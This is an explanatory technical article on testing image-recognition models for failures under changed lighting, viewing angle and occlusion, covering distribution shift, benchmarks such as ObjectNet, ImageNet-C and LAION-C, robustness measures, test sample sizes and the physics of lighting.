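# Image-recognition models under changed lighting, viewing angle and occlusion: testing for failure, finding its cause and choosing remedies

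## What an image-recognition model learns and what a change of conditions does to it

An image-recognition model is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and outputs what the picture shows, such as the word "bicycle" or a box around each pedestrian. Such programs inspect goods on production lines, help to steer cars and pick out suspicious areas on medical scans. Developers collect example pictures and use an optimisation procedure to adjust a very large formula until its outputs fit the examples, rather than writing rules for what a bicycle looks like. The examples cover some range of lighting, viewing angles and obstructions, and a model that does well inside that range may do much worse outside it. Nightfall, a camera mounted higher than usual or a parked van in front of the bicycle can each be enough to cause the drop in performance.

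### Training and testing

The simplest task is classification, in which the model assigns the whole picture to one class from a fixed list. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small, labelled greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Each picture is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. The model combines these numbers with its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, to produce a probability for each category. The ten probabilities add up to one.

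Training needs a measure of how wrong those probabilities are, called the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. A probability of 0.5 on the correct class gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and the average over these two pictures is 1.50. For n training images x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, training looks for the model f with the smallest average loss:

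(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The computer works through the images in small batches. For each batch, it calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, then moves all the weights a little. It usually passes through the whole set many times. Every image counts equally in the average loss, so if one image in a hundred is dark, dark images supply a hundredth of the terms, and if no images are dark, no step of training adjusts the weights for darkness.

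A low loss on the training images is weak evidence that a model will classify new images correctly, because a large model can memorise the images it was trained on. Developers therefore hold some images back for testing. Fashion-MNIST, for example, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Developers take the class with the highest probability as the model's answer for each test image and report accuracy, the fraction of answers that match the label. *Dive into Deep Learning* calculates that about 10,000 test images are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. This guarantee weakens if developers repeatedly use the same test set to choose between models.

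It also covers only images from the same source. Nearly all learning from labelled examples relies on the assumption that the images in use follow the same distribution as the training images. According to the lecture slides *distribution shift* (2022), Zoubin Ghahramani, a machine-learning researcher at Google, once called this assumption "the big lie of machine learning".

Detection requires locating objects as well as classifying them. A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class, so it can miss an object, draw a box around an empty stretch of road, or find an object and give it the wrong class. Changed conditions affect both detection and classification, but a single accuracy figure describes performance only on classification.

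### The main kinds of model

A convolutional network slides small filters over the picture. Each filter is a grid of weights that responds to one local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. Because the same filter runs over every position, moving an object to the left moves the responses to the left but leaves them otherwise much the same.

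A vision transformer has far less of this built in. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the picture into square patches, turned each patch into a list of numbers and let the layers of the network relate all the patches to one another. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. The network has to learn from data even which patches are next to each other. As a result, when trained only on ImageNet, the standard collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, their transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. The deficit disappeared with 14 million to 300 million training images.

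Vision-language models take both images and text, and there are two kinds. One kind matches pictures to captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced the best-known example, CLIP. It has two networks called encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained both encoders on 400 million captioned pictures gathered from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Training adjusted the encoders so that each picture's numbers were close to those of its own caption and far from those of every other caption in the batch. To classify a picture, the user writes out the class names, and CLIP returns the one whose numbers are closest to the picture's. On ImageNet, CLIP matched the original accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, without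 using any of ImageNet's training pictures.

Web-scale pretraining is a first round of training on hundreds of millions of internet images or more, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set for a particular task. Pretraining on this scale makes a model harder to judge, because nobody can say offhand which conditions 400 million pictures cover.

The other kind of vision-language model answers questions in words. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides it into a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output. Gemma 3, for instance, splits a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages these down to 256 tokens, the units that a language model otherwise uses for words and parts of words (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Qwen3-VL similarly uses a small connecting network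 to merge each two-by-two block of image features into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The encoder has often been trained beforehand. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the encoder of the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL first went through CLIP-style training, and its developers then trained the whole system to answer questions about pictures.

The language model can only guess at what the encoder fails to register, but its guesses are right more often than one might expect. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested open vision-language models on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL answered 90.2% of the questions correctly with the pictures and about 42% without them. A score near 42% on that test would therefore be no evidence that the model used the pictures.

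### One object, many images

The light that reaches a camera's sensor depends on the object, its orientation relative to the camera (its pose), the direction and strength of the lighting, the camera and its settings, and anything in between. Occlusion occurs when something in front of an object hides part of it. A central theme of Torralba, Isola and Freeman's textbook *Foundations of Computer Vision* (2024) is that people view the same physical scene from different angles, with different sensors and at different times. *Invariant object recognition based on extended fragments*, a study of how human vision copes with such changes, notes that a person rarely sees an object twice under the same conditions.

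A nuisance factor is one that changes the image but not the right answer. A model's output is invariant to a factor if the output stays the same when that factor changes. Whether a factor is a nuisance depends on the task. The direction a mug faces is a nuisance factor for a program that identifies products, but a robot arm needs that information to reach for the handle.

The number of combinations of lighting, viewing angle and occlusion grows quickly. The tests in *From Few to Many*, a work on face recognition, use 10 people in 9 poses under 45 lightings, which makes 405 pictures of each person even without occlusion. Moses and colleagues (1994), in *Face Recognition*, found that light and viewing direction almost always changed the image of a face more than a change of person did. Encodings that emphasised horizontal features were less affected by changes of light, but even with these,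 a system that only compared images would have failed to recognise up to 30% of the faces.

That result is about fairly direct comparison of images. A trained network computes something more elaborate, and the visible size of a change is a poor guide to how much it harms such a network's performance. Saxena and colleagues applied corruptions, meaning artificial degradations such as blur, noise or darkening, and measured the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on ordinary images minus accuracy on changed images, in percentage points. Averaged over nine open models on MMBench, the drop was 1.6 points for severe darkening and 8.1 points for mild glass blur, which looks like a much smaller change to a person. Testers therefore have to measure the effect of a given change on a given model rather than judge it by eye.

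Collections of photographs cover all this variation unevenly. *SNAP* (2025) calls uneven coverage of camera settings and lighting "capture bias", and introduces a collection that samples camera settings densely under controlled light, with tests for classification, detection and question answering. Saenko (2021) points out in *Is My Dataset Biased?* that no finite collection can hold every variation, yet researchers have traditionally measured progress on in-distribution images, which come from the same range of conditions as the training images. In Saenko's example, a pedestrian detector trained on pictures of people on the sidewalk could fail on jaywalkers. A held-out test made up of similar sidewalk pictures would not reveal that failure.

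### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. Images outside the training range are called out-of-distribution. Standard notation treats each image x and its correct label y as a random draw. P(x) describes how often each kind of image occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability that y is the correct label given image x. If the image is ambiguous, that probability is spread over more than one label.

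Changes of lighting, viewing angle and occlusion mostly belong under covariate shift, "covariate" being the statistician's word for an input. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition:

P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), while P_train(y | x) = P_test(y | x)

Dark pictures become more common, but the right label for any given picture is assumed to stay the same, so a bicycle photographed at midnight is still labelled a bicycle. The model may still mislabel the kinds of images that have become common. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, because a change in the labels alone can't be detected from the pictures. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of every cat suddenly becoming a "dog" and every dog a "cat" while the pictures stay the same.

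In a label shift, the mix of classes, P(y), changes, but the distribution of appearances within each class, P(x | y), does not. For example, a wildlife camera might be moved to a forest that has more foxes, but the foxes look the same as before. Some researchers also use the term semantic shift, which includes the arrival of classes that were absent from training. A classifier with a fixed list of classes cannot label these correctly.

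The two definitions can overlap. More foxes also means more fox pictures, so P(x) changes too, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes a case in which the same change satisfies both definitions. This happens when no image could belong to more than one class. If some images are ambiguous, the change may not satisfy both. Suppose that foxes and dogs are equally likely to produce a certain dim silhouette. The silhouette is a fox half the time if the animals are equally numerous, but 80% of the time if there are four foxes to every dog. P(y | x) has then changed, so the shift is no longer purely covariate. Night can easily bring both changes at once, with different animals about and more silhouettes. A test of what darkness does to a model therefore needs the same mix of classes in its day and night pictures.

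Adversarial images, in which an attacker computes a small change to the pixels to produce a wrong answer, are a separate problem. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, tested such attacks on a modern convolutional network that classified every clean image in a ten-class part of ImageNet correctly. A one-step attack lowered its accuracy to 89.4%. An attack that repeats the step many times, with the same limit on how much any pixel value may change, lowered it to 8.4%. Because these attacks search for the most damaging change within that limit, the figures don't measure accuracy under natural changes such as dusk. Defences against attacks also don't reliably help with natural changes. Gupta and Passerone cite work in which training against attacks made models worse on some naturally shifted images.

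### A worked example: day and night

Take a model that classifies vehicles in pictures from a roadside camera. It is right on 95% of daytime pictures and 60% of night-time pictures, an accuracy drop of 35 points. If a share s of the pictures comes from the night, its overall accuracy in per cent is

95 × (1 − s) + 60 × s = 95 − 35s

A model that is 95% accurate on day pictures and 60% accurate on night pictures scores 91.5% on a held-out test set in which 10% of the pictures were taken at night. In winter, when 40% of the pictures are taken after dark, its overall accuracy falls to 81%. The model's accuracy on each kind of picture is the same as before, and only P(x), the distribution of input pictures, has changed.

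A tester could have predicted this by measuring accuracy separately for day and night, then using the formula to calculate overall accuracy for any share of night pictures. A test set of 10,000 pictures would include 1,000 night pictures, enough to estimate the 60% night accuracy to within about three percentage points. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the general version for training, which weights each example by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in the available data. The same weights work for a test score. Here, each night picture gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and each day picture gets 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, which gives a weighted accuracy of 81%. The prediction assumes that winter nights look like the nights in the test set, so snow on the lens, for example, would make it unreliable.

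Now suppose that the developers collected pictures only by day. The held-out pictures come from the same collection, so the test gives 95%, which is higher than the 91.5% from the more complete test. The model's accuracy at night may again be 60%, but nobody has measured it, and it could as well be 30% or 90%. If 40% of the pictures in use are taken at night, these three values give overall accuracies of 81%, 69% and 93%, but the test result is 95% in every case. Reweighting doesn't help either, because the ratio for night pictures is now 0.4 divided by zero. Somebody has to take and label night pictures to measure the model's accuracy on them.

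## Setting the conditions to cover and building a test for them

To avoid a gap like the missing night pictures, testers have to decide which conditions the system must handle, then obtain labelled images of each.

### Listing the conditions of use

Each factor on the list should be measurable. For the roadside camera in the earlier example, light could range from full daylight through dusk and street lighting to an unlit road, with a light-meter reading for each level. The camera's height above the road and its direction relative to the vehicle, in degrees, define the viewing angle. Occlusion is the percentage of the vehicle's area that something else covers. An entry such as "poor visibility" is too vague, because two people would collect different pictures for it.

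The number of images needed to test every combination grows quickly. Four light levels, five angles and four levels of occlusion make 80 combinations, or 32,000 images at 400 per combination. Changing one factor at a time from a standard condition takes only 11 sets, or 4,400 images, but it can miss the worst failures. A model that loses 5 points at dusk and 10 points when a vehicle is half hidden may lose far more than 15 when a vehicle is half hidden at dusk. One compromise is to test each factor alone and add the combinations that are common at the site or dangerous to get wrong. Another is to choose the value of every factor at random for each image. This gives a good estimate of each factor's average effect, but there may be very few images of any particular combination.

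A test usually needs to cover more than lighting, viewing angle and occlusion. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers six nuisance factors, chosen partly because people can label them with reasonable effort: shape, pose, texture, context, weather and occlusion. Lighting is not a separate factor, so a team that copied this list would have no test for dusk. Zhao and colleagues also describe WildDash 2, a benchmark of difficult road scenes, whose developers used a risk analysis to identify ten "visual hazards", including overexposure and interior reflections. Considering what could go wrong at the site is a good way to find factors that a standard list leaves out.

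Test images can come from four sources, which differ mainly in how much the tester controls.

| Source | What the tester controls | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs taken to instructions | The object, its pose, the place and, with some effort, the light | Anything too costly, rare or dangerous to arrange |
| Photographs selected so that one factor differs | Which factor is unusual | Combinations, exact values, and conditions that people seldom photograph |
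| Rendered scenes | Every factor, exactly and in any combination | Whatever the 3D models and the simulated camera leave out |
| Artificial corruptions | The type and strength of the degradation, on the same pictures | Changes of pose, and most of what real light does to a scene |

### Photographs taken to instructions: ObjectNet

People post photographs that they want others to see, so a chair in a web photograph usually stands upright in a typical room. A model can learn this pose and setting along with the chair. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) removed many such regularities by telling people how to take each picture. Workers hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, photographed objects in their own homes. For each picture, software randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints (from above, at 45 degrees or from the side) and one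 of 50 object rotations.

Each worker was given ten objects described in words and picked one that was available. Barbu and colleagues showed no example pictures, because workers might then have looked for typical specimens. The worker's phone displayed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and an animation turned the box into the required pose. The phone then overlaid the box on the camera view, and the worker lined the object up with it. Workers could align objects to within about 20 degrees.

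Barbu and colleagues received 95,824 images from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000. The most common problem was that workers who didn't have the object photographed a picture of it on a screen (23% of images). Another 20% came from workplaces where many workers shared the same backgrounds. Each picture took about a minute and a half and workers earned about $10 an hour, so pay for the whole collection comes to roughly $24,000, which is not prohibitive for a company that needs to test its own products.

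The 50,000 images cover 313 classes of household object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. Barbu and colleagues tested six models dating from 2012 to 2018 on the shared classes and found that their accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Models pretrained on web-scale data have since scored much higher. In a preliminary test, seven people named the objects with about 95% accuracy, so most of the pictures were recognisable.

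To find out where the loss came from, Barbu and colleagues compared the accuracy of ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, at the best and worst settings of each factor. The gap was about 15 percentage points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers ranked the settings separately for each class before averaging. With only about 55 pictures per class and viewpoint, chance alone would put the best of the three viewpoints about 10 points above the worst if the true accuracy were 29% from each.

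A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence that the pictures are hard for a general reason. ResNet-152 scored 29% on the shared classes. Retraining its last layer on 8 ObjectNet images per class raised this to 39%, and using 64 images per class raised it only to 50%. On 11 other collections, 8 images per class typically added about 37 points. If the difficulty had come from some quirk of the phone pictures, a few examples should have raised the score more.

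Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, raised a different objection, that Barbu and colleagues had given the models whole scenes. ImageNet pictures usually show one object, often close up, while ObjectNet pictures often show several. Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 ObjectNet pictures of classes shared with ImageNet and ran models on the boxes alone. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than in the original paper, but still 25 to 35 points lower than on ImageNet. When Borji ran the boxes and the full pictures through the same code, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%.

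The larger gain is the fairer measure of boxing's effect, because Borji's own scores on full pictures were lower than the published ones, possibly because the image processing differed. Borji calculated that even if boxing added 30 points to the best published results, a gap of at least 15 points would remain. Framing therefore explains at least about a quarter of the reported drop, and perhaps two thirds. A box removes the other objects and also makes the target larger, so the experiment can't separate the effects of clutter and size. Anyone comparing two test sets should check that the objects fill a similar part of the frame in both.

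ObjectNet is also of little use for testing occlusion or lighting. Its objects are mostly centred and rarely hidden, and the instructions for photographing them did not specify the lighting.

### Photographs selected so that one factor differs: OOD-CV-v2

Workers can't turn a bus on its side to photograph it, so Zhao and colleagues instead searched the web for pictures that were unusual in one respect. They started from PASCAL3D+, an existing collection with labels for class, position and 3D pose, because images can only be out-of-distribution relative to some training set. They searched Google and Baidu for the names of ten classes combined with words likely to bring up odd examples, such as "car+hotdog" and "motorbike+batman". They discarded pictures in which more than one factor was unusual.

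For pose and shape, they also used the existing labels to split PASCAL3D+ so that the training and test pictures shared no poses or shapes. Three annotators removed training pictures that were too similar to the test pictures. This step is easy to forget, but without it a model may already have trained on the condition that is meant to be unusual in the test.

The resulting classification test has 3,887 in-distribution pictures and 13,762 out-of-distribution ones: 5,779 for occlusion, 2,250 for shape, 1,643 for context, 1,426 for pose, 1,382 for texture and 1,282 for weather. Each newly collected picture took about 15 minutes to label, or around 2,000 hours in total, largely because annotators had to fit a 3D model to each object.

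The occlusion pictures are partly artificial. Zhao and colleagues pasted cut-out people, animals and plants over 40–60% of the object and 20–40% of its surroundings. Pasting gives exact control over how much of the object is hidden, but the cut-outs cast no shadows on it.

With this design, a tester can attribute a drop in accuracy to one factor more safely than with ObjectNet, where everything varies at once. But the control depends on annotators noticing every change. A picture of a car in snow may also have flatter light than the training pictures, and an annotator may not count that as a second change. Because Zhao and colleagues discarded pictures with several unusual factors, testers can't use this set to test combinations.

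### Rendered scenes and artificial corruptions

A graphics program can show the same car under any lighting, at any angle and behind any obstacle, and it can record the correct label and exactly how much of the car is hidden. It is the only one of the four sources that can supply images for all 80 combinations in the roadside example with little extra effort per image. However, the images may not be realistic enough. Barbu and colleagues remark that simulated images are much easier for modern models than real ones, and Zhao and colleagues say it is unclear whether conclusions from such controlled images apply to the real world.

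A renderer can easily leave out sensor noise. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compared models trained on real photographs with models trained on generated images. Shot noise, the grain caused by the discrete nature of light, reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on photographs from 80.1% to 56.3%, and that of its counterpart trained on generated images from 42.9% to 5.1%. The paper's explanation is that real photographs already contain such flaws and generated images lack them. The experiment was about training, but a rendered night scene without noise would presumably be too easy a test for the same reason.

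*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard set of artificial corruptions. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation pictures, each at five severities. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather and daylight effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects, including low contrast and heavy compression. The paper asks researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test models on degradations absent from their training data.

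Some corruptions are harder than others, so the error measure compares each model with AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the model's error rate at severity s of corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)]

The mean over the 15 corruptions is called mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7%. A model can improve its mCE just by being more accurate on all pictures, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative version, which subtracts each model's error on clean pictures before dividing. Suppose a model misclassifies 24% of clean pictures and 60% of corrupted ones, while AlexNet misclassifies 44% and 80%. The model's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%, which is better than AlexNet's 100%. Its relative corruption error is (60 − 24)/(80 − 44), or 100%, because both models'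 error rates rise by 36 percentage points. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative robustness to corruption had hardly changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

### Measures of the loss

Let a₀ be a model's accuracy on ordinary images and a_c its accuracy under condition c. Four measures are in common use:

- accuracy drop: a₀ − a_c
- relative drop: (a₀ − a_c) / a₀
- worst-case drop: a₀ minus the lowest a_c of all the conditions tested
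- effective robustness: a_c − β(a₀), where β(a₀) is the accuracy that a fitted curve predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy a₀

The drop in percentage points and the relative drop can rank models differently. The roadside model fell 35 points from 95%, a relative drop of 37%. A model that goes from 70% by day to 40% at night drops only 30 points, but its relative drop is 43%. Neither figure should replace the accuracy itself, since the second model is less accurate both by day and at night.

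An average over conditions can hide one in which the system is useless, but the worst-case drop reveals it. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) use a similar measure for segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel). They take a model's lowest score over 15 corruptions at one severity.

Effective robustness is useful for judging whether a remedy has done anything beyond making the model better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced it with an example of two models. Model A scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, and model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly better on shifted images, but a model with 90% ordinary accuracy should perhaps have done better still. To say how much better, Taori and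 colleagues plotted ordinary accuracy against shifted accuracy for 78 standard ImageNet models. The points lay close to a straight line once they had converted each accuracy x to its logit, ln(x/(1 − x)). The prediction is therefore

logit(β(x)) = w × logit(x) + b

with w and b fitted to the standard models. If w were 1 and b were −0.6, the curve would predict 68.7% for A and 83.2% for B. A's effective robustness would be +6.3 points and B's −7.2.

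A remedy can raise effective robustness and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on ordinary images so much that accuracy on shifted images also falls. Taori and colleagues therefore also report how much the remedy changes accuracy on shifted images, and they say that both this change and effective robustness should be positive.

The choice of ordinary test set can change which models seem more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP-style models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned web pictures. The YFCC models seemed more robust when the ordinary test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models did when it was held-out YFCC pictures. In both cases, the models that had not trained on the ordinary test's kind of picture did worse on it, so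 the curve predicted too low a shifted accuracy for them. Shi and colleagues instead predict shifted accuracy from both ordinary tests together. In a similar comparison on small images, this reduced the apparent advantage of ImageNet models from 3.9 points to 0.6. Readers of reports that web-trained models have high effective robustness therefore need to check which ordinary test the researchers used.

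### How many images each condition needs

If a model is right on a share p of n independent test images, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.8 and n = 400, the square root is 0.02 and the margin is about 4 points either way. The margin is about 8 points with 100 images and about 2 with 1,600, so halving it takes four times as many images. The difference between two accuracies has a wider margin than either accuracy alone. If a model scores 80% on 400 ordinary images and 70% on 400 different images taken at dusk, the drop is 10 points, plus or minus 6. Photographing the same objects in both conditions usually narrows that margin, because easy and hard objects then affect both scores alike.

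The formula doesn't work for small sets. OOD-CV-v2 has only 12 pictures of sofas in unusual weather. A model that got all 12 right would have a margin of zero, as if its accuracy were certainly 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), which covers tests of language models, warns against using the formula on small sets and describes two alternatives, the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals. The Wilson interval for 12 out of 12 runs from 76% to 100%.

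Testing for a failure that must almost never happen, such as missing a pedestrian, takes many images. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so zero failures in n trials rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above roughly 3/n. A perfect score on 400 images is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.75%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 images without a failure for each condition.

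The images have to be independent for any of this to hold. Four hundred video frames of the same parked van are closer to one image than to 400. Testers should also expect the worst of many conditions to look worse than it is. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in all 80 combinations of the roadside example, and each were tested with 400 images, the lowest score would still be about 75% by chance. Retesting the worst condition on new images would show how much of the drop is real.

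### When the test is no longer new: LAION-C

ImageNet contained few blurred or noisy pictures, so ImageNet-C tested models trained on it under unfamiliar conditions. Models trained on web images have probably seen such pictures. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a very large public collection of captioned web images used for pretraining, and easily found pictures resembling the noise, blur, weather and digital effects of ImageNet-C. A web-trained model may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because it has learned to cope with new conditions, or only because it trained on these ones. Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested averaged around 60% or more on ImageNet-C, and the scores no longer separated the models well.

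Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. To check this, Li and colleagues measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between collections. They ran every picture through a CLIP-style image encoder and summarised each collection by the mean μ of the encoder's outputs and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the outputs vary together. The distance is

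FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The distance between two collections is zero when they have the same mean and covariance. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. There is no threshold at which pictures start to count as new, so these figures show only that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is. The web-trained models also did worse on LAION-C, which suggests the same.

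Li and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, and used 273 pictures of each. Applying six distortions at five strengths to each picture gave about 131,000 test images. They tested 58 vision models and two general vision-language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also ran 11,400 trials with 19 people in a darkened laboratory. In each trial, the person saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons.

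A low score would not be good evidence of a weakness in the model if the distortions had destroyed the information needed to answer. To check this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one large vision transformer on more than 336,000 training pictures with the same distortions. For each distortion, the table gives that model's accuracy before and after fine-tuning, the accuracy of the best person, and the accuracy of the best of the 18 models whose scores they list. All figures are percentages averaged over the five distortion strengths, and guessing would give about 6%.

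| Distortion | Best person | Best model | One model before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: tiles replaced by other pictures of similar colour | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 → 80.6 |
| Vertical lines: picture redrawn in short strokes | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 → 93.6 |
| Glitched: regions and colour channels shifted sideways | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 → 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard: brightness altered square by square | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 → 97.8 |
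| Geometric shapes: overlapping shapes on top | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 → 89.8 |
| Stickers: small patches of other pictures on top | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 → 67.4 |

The large gains from fine-tuning show that the distorted pictures contain enough information for a much better score, although stickers remain hard. The best models were within five points of the best person on mosaic, vertical lines and glitched pictures, and well ahead on the other three distortions. Averaged over all six, the best single model scored 67.5%, the best people 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. GPT-4o scored 54.1%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. A few years earlier, people had clearly outperformed models in tests of this type.

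These results don't show that the best models now see hidden objects better than people do. At the highest strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object and the shapes about 93%, and Li and colleagues suspect that models then use what remains of the background. Background is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training images but not in general. A model that recognises boats by the water around them would fail on a boat on a trailer. The models' mistakes also differed from people's. On a scale from 0 (no more agreement than chance) to 1 (failing on exactly the same pictures), the models stayed below 0.5. The people also had only a few seconds per picture.

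LAION-C will become less useful as a test, as ImageNet-C has, if its pictures end up in training data. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it, and Barbu and colleagues put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet picture so that anyone could search for leaked copies. A team testing its own system can more simply keep its test pictures off the internet.

### What artificial distortions can say about real conditions

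Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial corruptions was only weakly correlated with robustness to real changes. The correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, was 0.24, where 1 is perfect. But ImageNetV2 doesn't consist of foggy or dark pictures, so this result doesn't show whether performance in artificial fog predicts performance in real fog.

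Agnihotri and colleagues studied that question for road scenes. They took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street pictures, and compared their scores on artificially corrupted Cityscapes pictures with those on ACDC, a set of real street pictures taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The average score over all corruptions correlated fairly well with the real scores, at 0.76. For individual conditions, the correlation was 0.87 between artificial and real snow, 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between the brightness corruption and real night. The low figure for night is less surprising given that the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. Even a darkening filter would leave out headlights, glare and the noise that cameras produce in low light.

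Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable stand-in for comparing models. That seems right on average but too strong for night and fog, the conditions a road system most needs to handle well. A correlation also depends only on the models' order and relative spacing, so it could be perfect even if every model lost twice as much in real snow as in artificial snow. The artificial test would then understate every loss by half.

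LAION-C is further still from any real condition, since no camera in use will photograph a mosaic of other photographs. A good score is some evidence that a model handles unexpected conditions in general, and a poor one is a reason for caution, but you can't work out accuracy at dusk from either. Artificial distortions are most useful for easy, repeatable checks, such as confirming after each round of retraining that a model hasn't become more sensitive to noise. Testing on 400 independent night photographs from the actual camera measures accuracy at night directly, to within about 4 or 5 percentage points.

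## Testing changes of lighting

A night photograph is darker than a daytime one, and its light comes from different directions and has a different colour because street lamps replace the sky as the light source. Headlights can also cause glare, and fog or dust can reduce contrast. A developer can't tell from a single accuracy figure for night images which of these changes causes the errors, so each needs its own test.

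Rendered scenes make it easy to change one property of the light at a time. *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* (2026), a paper on robot control, uses 868 lighting variants from LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks. Each variant alters one property: the light's colour, its direction, the strength of the highlights on glossy surfaces, or whether objects cast shadows. A tester with a real lamp can separate the effects of position and brightness by moving the lamp while keeping the reading of a light meter beside the object constant, then dimming the lamp without moving it.

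### Direction, shadows and colour

Matte surfaces roughly follow Lambert's rule:

brightness = L × ρ × cos θ

L is the strength of the light, ρ is the surface's reflectance (the share of light it reflects), and θ is the angle between the direction to the lamp and a line perpendicular to the surface. When θ is greater than 90 degrees, the surface faces away from the lamp and gets no direct light.

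Suppose the two sides of a nose face 45 degrees to the left and right of the camera, and both have a reflectance of 0.5. A lamp of strength 1 placed 30 degrees to the left is 15 degrees from the direction the left side faces and 75 degrees from the direction the right side faces, so the left side has a brightness of 0.48 and the right side 0.13. If the lamp moves to 30 degrees on the right, the two values swap. Halving the lamp's strength halves both values, but the brighter side is still 3.7 times as bright as the other. A model that relies on which areas are lighter than their neighbours can therefore work well when the lamp is dimmed but fail when it moves.

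In 1997, Moses followed the 1994 comparison of faces with a fuller study, written with Yael Adini and Shimon Ullman. They photographed 25 men from the front, lit once from the left and once from the right. A face counted as missed if its two pictures differed more from each other than pictures of two different men under the same light did. Comparing raw pixels missed all 25 faces, but missed none when the only change was a smile. They then tried 107 ways of processing the pictures, such as extracting edges. Most missed over half the faces, and the best missed five. People identified more than 97% of the faces under similar conditions.

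The best methods again emphasised horizontal features, such as the mouth and eyebrows. The test may overstate how well they work, because the lamp only moved sideways. Moses and Ullman had also shown that no useful function of a single picture is invariant to lighting for every possible object. A method can avoid this limit by using knowledge of a particular class of objects. The method in *From Few to Many* modelled the set of pictures that each person's face could produce under different lightings, and matched a new picture to the nearest set. It made almost no errors except under the most extreme lighting directions. Trained networks have since replaced these methods, but moving a lamp to the other side of an object still reverses its light and dark areas, and a test set lit from only one side can't measure how this affects recognition.

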